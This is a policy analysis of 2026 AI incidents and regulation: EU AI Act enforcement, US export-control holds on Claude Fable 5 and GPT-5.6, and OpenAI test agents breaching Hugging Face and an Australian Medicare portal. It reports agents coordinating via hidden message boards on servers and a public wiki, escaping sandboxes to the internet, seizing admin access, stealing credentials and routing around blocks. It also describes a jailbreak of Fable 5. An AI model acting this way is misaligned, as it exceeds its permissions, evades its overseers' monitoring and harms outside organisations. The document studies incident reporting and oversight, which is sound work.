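The summer's breaches led to further requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report without independently verifying it, says both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily but the AI Office judged them insufficient. Because the companies provided the documents voluntarily, it isn't clear whether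 either had filed an incident report under Article 55.

The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European companies, and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments since. The French technology site KultureGeek reports in *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* that each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November. That was more than four months after the attack on Hugging Face.

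On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. At that point, the Commission had not fined either company or announced any restriction on their models.

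### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic may answer that the Act does not apply to these incidents. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act regulates models placed on the EU market and excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. The agents escaped during tests. If the exclusion covers those tests, the developers did not have to report the incidents to the AI Office, however serious they were.

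The Commission reads the law differently. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an official told journalists that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On this view, a company's duties begin when its safety measures fail, so the Commission could respond to an escape but perhaps not inspect the test environment beforehand.

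Parts of the text support a broader reading. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. The research exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Article 52 notice can fall due while a model is still in training, which would be odd if the Act had no force before release. Another route, which Bloomberg's sources mentioned, is to treat the escapes as evidence that the companies had failed to assess risks properly during internal research.

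The companies also have a reasonable case. The exclusion is explicit, and OpenAI intended its hacking test to run in an isolated environment, not in real-world conditions. Its agents also attacked Hugging Face before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules. Signatories had been expected to follow the Code since August 2025, but a company might contest a fine for conduct that ended before enforcement began. No court has ruled on these questions.

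Models that never reach the market are harder still to cover. A company could use a powerful model in-house for months, and the exclusion might apply the whole time if the company never offered the model in Europe. California at least receives summaries about internal use.

### The wiki and the "serious incident" line

On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed a Reuters report that a swarm of its agents had used several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, as a message board. Company officials had known about this for weeks. OpenAI said that it needed to expand its practices for disclosing misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developer intends, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting it.

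*AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) argues that European law would not have required a report either. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers four outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Nobody died because of the wiki, and no infrastructure failed. Harm to property is the only category that might apply, and a few unwanted posts on an abandoned site would hardly count as serious. Hennis, who writes for a training company, presents this as his own inference, not a regulator's ruling.

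Hennis tests the wiki incident against the four outcomes in the Act, but he does not consider the Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. This category probably covers the attack on Hugging Face, if the Act applies to testing at all, so a European report might have been due even though a California official saw no duty to report. The category fits the wiki incident less well, because posting on a public wiki does not normally require breaking into it and no published account describes serious damage to the site. Hennis therefore seems right that the incident fell below the reporting threshold.

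It was still worth knowing about, because agents that can leave messages for one another on outside websites can coordinate where their developer may not be looking. If the AI Office had heard of this early, it could have asked other companies whether their agents did the same. A reporting rule could cover agents that communicate outside the channels their developer monitors, whether or not anyone suffers harm. A broader duty to report every odd thing an agent does online would give the Office more reports than it could handle.

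### Are the powers enough?

In *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier says the EU's rules are "fully fit for purpose". He argues that companies must assess and reduce risks or face large fines or even a ban, and that the rules have already made them give information to regulators. Such threats can work even if the Commission never acts on them, since a company that fears a recall may fix a problem before the Commission asks. But Regnier declined to say what the companies had disclosed, so outsiders cannot check whether any of it led to a safer model.

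Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, disagree. They say the rules do not cover research, testing or development, which Regnier disputes. They also regret that the EU shelved plans for AI liability rules, which would have made it easier to hold developers responsible for harm. Under such rules, a victim could have sought compensation without waiting for the Commission to act on a report.

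Staffing is a more practical worry. The AI Office has about 125 employees, and enforcing the rules on frontier models is only part of its work. Benifei wants it to have more technical staff, political backing and operational independence, and Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told AFP that it needed "far more people and technical expertise". The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, and it can call on the scientific panel, which includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A team of this size may be able to read a company's answers, but repeating the company's most demanding tests on several new models a year would be much harder.

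Others doubt that the Commission will use its powers against American companies. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US firms, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to add to the tension. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups have urged EU leaders to support full enforcement. The lack of a fine by December is weak evidence that the Commission is timid, because four months is a short time for a new regulator to investigate two large companies. It would be more worrying if the Commission accepted the November replies without requiring any change in how the companies isolate and monitor their tests.

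The Commission can restrict a model sold in Europe, but it has less leverage when a company, or its government, keeps the model elsewhere. The US government had tightly restricted the distribution of Anthropic's model Mythos abroad, and the EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of negotiations before it could test the model, according to La Gazette France's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*. The Commission could have threatened to bar Mythos from the European market, but that would not have helped its experts learn what the model could do. An EU official admitted that the same thing could happen again.

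## The US holds on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6: capability warnings followed by a veto

In June 2026 the US government forced a frontier model off the market, which California's officials cannot do and the European Commission has not yet done. The US government had no AI statute to rely on, and an order President Trump had signed ten days earlier stated that it created no licensing system for AI models. Officials used export controls instead. Two weeks later they asked a second company to hold back its model, and it agreed.

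### What developers had promised to report

Federal officials depended largely on the companies' own safety policies to learn about dangerous capabilities. Anthropic promised in the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to notify a US government body if a model needed more than the company's baseline safeguards. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, Google DeepMind only aims to share information with the appropriate authorities if a model reaches one of its capability thresholds and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The clause doesn't apply if Google believes its safeguards have dealt with the risk. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework provided for publishing test results alongside major releases but included no general promise to warn a government first.

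In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its member companies had also signed an agreement to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A developer could honour the agreement in full without telling any government official.

None of these documents gave the federal government a right to be notified. Under SB 53, California can enforce a large developer's promise to give notice, but only while the developer keeps that promise in its published framework.

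### The June executive order

Trump's 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a testing scheme. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer could ask whether its unfinished model qualified. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

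The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer three days or none. The order does not specify what should happen if government testers find something alarming. They could not block a release, since section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. In effect, the government could receive notice and a chance to run tests, but only if the developer chose to give notice.

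The order did give officials one practical use for what they learned. It directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to find and confirm software flaws and decide which to patch first. If testers discovered that a model could break into banks, the clearinghouse could help the banks fix their software before the model's release, without anyone needing power over the model.

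A White House official later described the order as barring any mandatory licensing, but its text is narrower. Section 3 creates no licensing power, but another clause preserves the authority agencies already have by law, including the Commerce Department's authority over exports.

### Ninety minutes to withdraw Fable 5

Anthropic had released its Mythos line of models cautiously. The first version, released in April, could find unknown security flaws and combine them into working attacks. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Anthropic gave it first to 12 American technology and financial firms, and later to about 40 more, so that they could repair their software before hackers found the same flaws. On 9 June, Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. It gave Mythos 5 to trusted partners and put Fable 5, which had extra safeguards against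 hacking requests, on general sale.

*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had notified the government of the upcoming release several times and that the government had not objected. Anthropic said that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

But relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. More recently, the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and Anthropic had then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the NSA was already pushing for emergency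 export controls before Fable's launch.

The warning that led to the hold came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and had promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials on another subject. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. It isn't clear whether Amazon acted entirely on its own initiative. Fortune (2026) noted that Politico had quoted an unnamed source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

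On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could have access to either model. The letter warned of criminal and civil penalties.

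The letter required prior approval for foreign users but left Anthropic free to serve Americans. However, the company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, and the restriction also applied to its own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone, so the letter worked as a stop order for American users.

### What officials told Anthropic

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic had to infer the government's case, and had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the directive.

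The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the finding was. David Sacks, who was advising the administration, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

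Anthropic's later tests support its account, with one correction. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, said the researchers had asked the sort of questions ordinary defenders ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

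Anthropic had an obvious stake in these results, but the government never published evidence against them. Officials might reasonably have feared that a technique that unlocked minor help could be extended to unlock more. If that was their reason, they didn't give it to Anthropic in writing.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what technical evaluations the department had relied on, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, when it had first raised its concerns with Anthropic, and who would decide whether to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They requested a reply by 26 June.

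### How the suspension ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but talks reached an impasse on Tuesday 16 June. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department centre that evaluates advanced models, tested both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the safeguards that officials treated as inadequate on 12 June were already good,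 though not perfect.

Lutnick's letter lifting the controls listed three commitments by Anthropic. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, describes them as commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and inform it of malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter set no criteria for doing so and provided for no hearing or appeal.

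The hold therefore created a new duty to notify, backed by the threat of another shutdown. The exact terms of that duty are secret. Anthropic publicly promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to give them earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. It did not commit to a deadline for these notices.

### GPT-5.6: a request before release

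OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before the Fable order, and officials had been able to preview its capabilities. The White House cybersecurity and science policy offices then asked the company to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

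On 24 June, Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Axios' source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. Sources cited by Tom's Hardware described the call as a warning not to release the model to the public without agencies' approval.

The next day, Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during a preview period, The Information reported. The preview began on 26 June, and Quartz (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that it would cover 20 partners. OpenAI complied but wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

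CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but Fortune (2026) noted that he didn't say what they were. The public therefore cannot tell whether the hold led OpenAI to fix a serious weakness, a trivial one, or something unrelated to safety.

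Accounts conflicted on whether the government had approved anything. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the end of the hold quoted a White House official who said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decided when to release their models. That is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo or with Lutnick's announcement about the other hold. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quoted him as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

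The official was formally right about GPT-5.6, since no published order forbade the release and OpenAI could have gone ahead. But OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its two best models in one evening. A person familiar with the Fable order had told Axios that it created "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would not risk defying the White House.

### The August framework and the Astra warning

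Both companies had asked for a codified process to replace case-by-case decisions. Officials completed the voluntary framework in early August, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details. Another Axios report, *Scoop* (2026), cited sources who said the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excluded models with openly published weights. Developers unsure whether a model qualified could ask officials, but outsiders could not check the answer because the text was not public.

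According to a September Axios *Scoop* (2026), the framework also had no process for publicly reporting incidents involving unreleased models, even though the White House completed it after one such incident, the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI gave its next major capability warning itself. Reuters reported that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. Under the framework's 2025 version, a model at this level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating, and two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations.

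OpenAI published the warning about four weeks before the release began, so officials, customers and operators of exposed networks could read it. The company also announced that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full hacking abilities and that the public version would refuse advanced hacking requests. This was more openness than either June hold had involved, and it gave defenders some time to prepare. But OpenAI stood to earn money from Astra, and it had also set the Critical threshold, run the tests and chosen the restrictions.

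### Did the government have the legal power?

Commerce acted against Anthropic through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two main problems with the government's use of the letter.

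The regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. But the order applied to every foreign national, and the letter included no explanation of which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

The second problem is that using a model may not be an export. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable sends a prompt and gets an answer, and never sees the model's weights or source code. Commerce has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

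The government could reply that foreign laboratories can train a copy of a model on its answers, a practice known as distillation. The Harvard essay disputes this argument on the grounds that engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude that version.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic and calls the authority plausible. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that helped someone build such a tool might itself be controlled technology. But this theory covers only particular answers, so it justifies a ban on all foreign access only if the safeguards fail to block those answers, and whether they did was in dispute. Rozenshtein also points out that export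 controls had not traditionally covered remote access, which is why the House had passed a bill in January to extend them to it.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that no possible source of authority permitted the order. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later. The GPT-5.6 hold was harder to challenge in court, because OpenAI had agreed to a request and there was no published order for a judge to review.

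### The case for and against the holds

The Fable hold shows that notice alone may not take a model off sale, even when officials consider it dangerous. Officials had known about the model for weeks and learned of the jailbreak two days after launch, but Anthropic disagreed with them about the danger and kept selling it. If the officials were right, only a binding order would have removed the danger that day.

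In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim defended the holds but was frustrated to watch the government scramble without standards for what makes a model safe to release. He still thought it was good that the government was acting at all, and that a chaotic system might soon give way to a better one.

An administration official was more specific, telling Axios that models at the level of Mythos or above had to go through the government so that it could first make sure the national security agencies' own defences were strong enough. Allowing time to strengthen defences is a good reason to delay a release, but a weaker reason to withdraw a model that defenders are already using for that work. Hashim's newsletter, Transformer, carried a report that the NSA itself lost access to Mythos during the dispute. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, another Transformer article, argued that the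 shutdown had not improved safety at all.

Critics also objected that nobody outside the government knew what standard Anthropic had failed to meet. The official told Axios that other models did not reach the bar set by Mythos, but the government had not published that bar. Because of the earlier feud, some suspected the order was meant to punish Anthropic. The GPT-5.6 hold weakens that suspicion, since officials also restricted OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the president, once its model reached a similar level. Even so, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes, whereas they sent OpenAI a request before launch and allowed it a staged release.

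In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent process set out in statute. It has since begun drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so that companies and officials can agree on when to act. The scale would rate a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure.

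*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes that Congress create an agency to check warnings and give it the legal power to act on what it finds. For an acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to test the specific claim. It could then impose a temporary restriction, which would lapse unless the agency issued written findings within 30 days. A narrow jailbreak might lead only to a patch and monitoring. The agency would need far more staff than CAISI, which Rasser says has about 30 people.

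Rasser also worries about who gives the warnings. Amazon invests in Anthropic and also sells its own AI services. Its private call to a cabinet secretary led to a global shutdown, and there is no public record of anyone independently checking its claim. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched". If reporting a narrow flaw can take a product off the market overnight, some researchers may hesitate to tell the government about real dangers, and a competitor may have reason to exaggerate small ones.

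## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and on an Australian health portal

Amazon's warning about Fable 5 reached a cabinet secretary on the day the company's chief executive raised the matter. In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI wrote to a public email inbox to tell Australia that one of its agents had got into a government health portal 84 days earlier. That intrusion came in June, a few weeks before other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was slow to discover both intrusions. The delay mattered less to Hugging Face, which caught the intruders itself, than to Australian officials, who apparently didn't know about the intrusion until OpenAI wrote to them.

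### The warnings inside OpenAI

The July attack on Hugging Face grew out of an OpenAI test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, but there were signs of trouble two months earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents in its training runs had begun by mid-May to leave notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. By 26 May some of them had reached the internet without permission, and at about that time an internal team noticed the notes and the unauthorized connections. Also on 26 May, agents used login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online to create a repository on the site. OpenAI found no evidence linking this episode to the July attack, but anyone at the company who spotted it could have told Hugging Face to cancel the tokens.

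On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents probing OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using a server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the server failed under the agents' heavy use. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, so they took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The next day OpenAI reported a flaw in the server's software to its maker, JFrog. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet.

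Several people at OpenAI therefore knew some of the facts before the attack. But the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described a series of warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of these warnings could have prompted an earlier response.

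A reporting deadline that runs from discovery would be hard to apply to these events. OpenAI's responders saw the message board on 27 June, but the company's leaders understood it only later, and a lawyer could argue that either date counts as discovery. A company whose staff don't pass such findings upwards could honestly report a late discovery date. OpenAI has since promised triggers for escalating cases of misaligned behaviour, and clearer rules on who decides whether to pause a test or tell the people affected.

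During these weeks, only OpenAI could have stopped the tests. JFrog could repair its own product, and it learned of the flaw within a day, perhaps because software companies have long reported flaws to the maker. They have no similar custom of reporting when an agent takes over its own developer's server.

### Hugging Face catches the intruders

The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July, and the intrusion lasted until Monday 13 July. They ran commands on 41 servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, which is shorter than even California's 24-hour emergency deadline.

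Hugging Face found the intrusion without OpenAI's help, through AI tools that sort its security alerts. Its staff then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They also used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, in hours rather than the usual days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, advised users to replace their access tokens and check recent activity on their accounts. The company had also reported the break-in to law enforcement. It knew that an autonomous system had attacked it, but not who was running the system or which model it used.

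OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On Sunday 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised a new alarm about agents on its internal systems. Responders began stopping the hacking tests that day but did not yet suspect a connection to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in the evidence. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, told Hugging Face and began to contain them. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published the same day, attributed the attack to "an AI agent framework".

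OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July, writing that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally" (OpenAI, 2026). That was true only in a narrow sense, because according to the August report, the alarm of 19 July concerned actions on OpenAI's own systems that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and Hugging Face's evidence helped establish the connection. The announcement also called one of the two models involved a "pre-release model", but OpenAI explained a week later that it was an internal research prototype that the company had never intended to release. Early notices often contain such errors, which is a good reason to require updates, as the EU's Code of Practice does.

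Shutting everything down took longer. By 23 July staff had reported that all work using the prototype and closely related models had ended, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype itself. On 29 July it shut down one more version it had since found. No official in California or at the European Commission could have ordered these steps in July.

OpenAI described the agents' message board on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference, and published its full report on 26 August. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research released a 91-page analysis the same day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, although another account puts the start of that period at 26 June. If Fortune is right, the review did not cover the alarms of 27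 June and 5 July or the signs seen in May, and the public must rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of how it handled them.

### Who would have gained from a notice

A duty to notify victims would have helped Hugging Face little in July, because OpenAI told the company on the same day that it linked the attack to its own agents. Hugging Face had contained the attack by then.

During the four days between Hugging Face's public notice and OpenAI's call, Hugging Face and the police were looking for an attacker that neither could identify. Hugging Face also had trouble analysing the attack with commercial models, because their safety filters could not distinguish its investigators from attackers and blocked requests that contained real attack code. It had to run an openly published model on its own machines instead. Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it admitted Hugging Face to a programme that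 gives trusted defenders fuller use of its models. An earlier notice would have brought that help sooner, but OpenAI could not have given one until it knew what had happened.

Some other companies had more to gain from being notified. OpenAI disclosed on 28 July that during the Hugging Face attack its agents had also got into four accounts on four other services, using credentials that were already public. The agents used one account to relay traffic and another to store data. Other tests affected a few more accounts. OpenAI promised to keep notifying the services' owners directly, so that an owner who had detected nothing could lock the account and look for further damage. A legal duty to notify would make that promise enforceable, and would most help companies that lack Hugging Face's ability to detect an attack.

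A report to a government after 20 July could have helped officials warn other developers to check their own test environments, but it could not have protected Hugging Face, whether or not California's law required the report.

A near-miss report on 6 July might have helped. OpenAI knew by then that agents in a hacking test had seized control of an internal server, and it was about to restart such tests. An official who received the report could have asked why OpenAI believed the agents were now contained. If the answer was poor, the official would have needed either OpenAI's cooperation or a power to keep the tests suspended. But preparing the report might itself have helped. OpenAI's leaders had not yet understood the responders' findings, and somebody senior would probably have had to read them before the company sent them to the state.

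A law could avoid swamping the recipient by setting a narrow trigger for near misses, such as agents taking administrator-level control of a system they were not supposed to control. An executive at the security firm Mitiga has tried to count the wider category of unauthorised actions during training and testing. He wrote in December, in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that four developers had disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October, and that his own tally was probably above 80. Even 80 reports in four months is about five a week, which a small office could read. There may be many more cases that developers have not disclosed or noticed, and a legal duty would get some of them reported.

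### The Medicare portal

The agent that entered the Australian portal had the much more ordinary task of researching public medical spending, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, which carries a Reuters report. 24-ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare*, an Albanian-language account, adds that the agent was repeatedly blocked, tried other routes and obtained both public and non-public files. The portal, run by the government agency Services Australia, held aggregate statistics about subsidised medicines and Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme, but no individual medical records.

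Accounts of the incident's extent differ. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) summarises a Guardian report that the agent accessed data from Services Australia and three other systems. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a reposted news story, puts the total at three government websites. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the effect on privacy "minor" but said the incident was serious because a similar one elsewhere could do more harm.

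The TechRadar article counts 84 days from the Medicare breach to OpenAI's notice, which places the breach on 18 June. OpenAI did not discover it until August. On 28 July, 40 days after the breach, OpenAI wrote that it had identified no other activity as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. That statement may have been sincere, since a developer can report only what it has found and OpenAI was still searching its records.

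OpenAI discovered the breach in August, so at least 44 of the 84 days had passed before it knew. It then took between 10 and 40 days to write to Australia. A reporting deadline could have shortened only this later period. If Australia had required a report within 15 days of discovery, OpenAI's email would have been on time only if it had discovered the breach on or after 26 August. A 72-hour deadline would have expired no later than 3 September, a week before the email. To shorten the earlier period, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents more closely, or Services Australia would have had to detect the intrusion itself.

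The table follows the news from the portal to the cabinet.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could act, and how |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | An OpenAI agent enters the portal | OpenAI, by stopping the agent; Services Australia, by blocking it, but neither noticed |
| August | OpenAI discovers the breach | OpenAI, by telling Services Australia |
| Early September | The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, meets OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman | Altman, by telling Marles, if he knew |
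| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for reports of security flaws | Services Australia, by closing the portal and alerting security officials |
| 15 September | The Australian Signals Directorate learns of the breach | The Directorate, by helping Services Australia and checking other government systems |
| Later in September | The government announces the breach and orders a rapid review | Albanese and his ministers, by changing policy or proposing a law |

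### Five days in a public inbox

The email was five paragraphs long and ended with "Best", according to Bot Mutiny. The Guardian reported in October that OpenAI had used AI to help write it. Such an inbox normally receives reports from outsiders who have found a weakness in a government website. OpenAI may have chosen it for that reason, much as it had reported the flaw in JFrog's software to JFrog. But OpenAI also had to explain in the email that its own agent had gained access without permission and taken files. People who handle intrusions needed to see that news, which was easy to overlook among routine reports.

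The notification took five days to reach the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency that runs the national cyber security centre. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, later said that the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. He presumably meant in a typical case. In this case the agent had already got in and left, but if his figure is even roughly right, five days was long enough for someone else to get in the same way.

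OpenAI also had an opportunity to tell a senior official in person. HeadTopics reports that Marles met Altman about a week before OpenAI formally informed the government. It is not clear whether Altman already knew of the breach. Marles nonetheless described engagement with frontier developers as one of the review's central recommendations. Such contacts may be valuable, but this meeting evidently did not lead to a notice, and a legal duty to notify would not depend on what the people at a meeting happened to know.

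Albanese and three ministers called the disclosure "inadequate" in their joint release on the incident. OpenAI had already apologised on 29 September, writing that it should have handled its response better.

Services Australia could protect itself by switching off its own website, without a veto over OpenAI's models. According to 24-ore, it has closed the portal for good and is moving the public data to another government site. It could have closed the portal in August if OpenAI had written to it at once. But closing the portal could not protect anyone else. If the same agent had moved on to a hospital or a bank, only OpenAI could have stopped it at the source.

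The difference between the two cases also shows how much depends on a victim's own records. In the TechRadar article, Mitiga's executive complained that the guidance three US federal agencies published in October on such incidents mainly addresses organisations that train or test agents. He wants potential victims to keep logs that an agent cannot reach, and to check the agent's own account of its actions. His firm sells security services, so he has an interest in this advice, but it fits what happened at Hugging Face, which reconstructed the attack within hours from its own records and later used them to help OpenAI recognise its agents.

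### What OpenAI and the police told parliament

An Australian parliamentary inquiry into AI heard evidence on the breach in October. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the inquiry for the agents' access to government websites. CNA reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome laws requiring them to report data breaches by their agents. They acknowledged that, for now, they could choose whether to notify.

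Developers might support such a law because it would tell them whom to notify and how soon, and would bind competitors who would rather keep quiet. It would also burden them much less than a law that let officials halt their tests. The duty they endorsed is also fairly narrow. A "data breach" would cover the Medicare files, but perhaps not agents that seize an internal server or leave messages for one another on an abandoned wiki.

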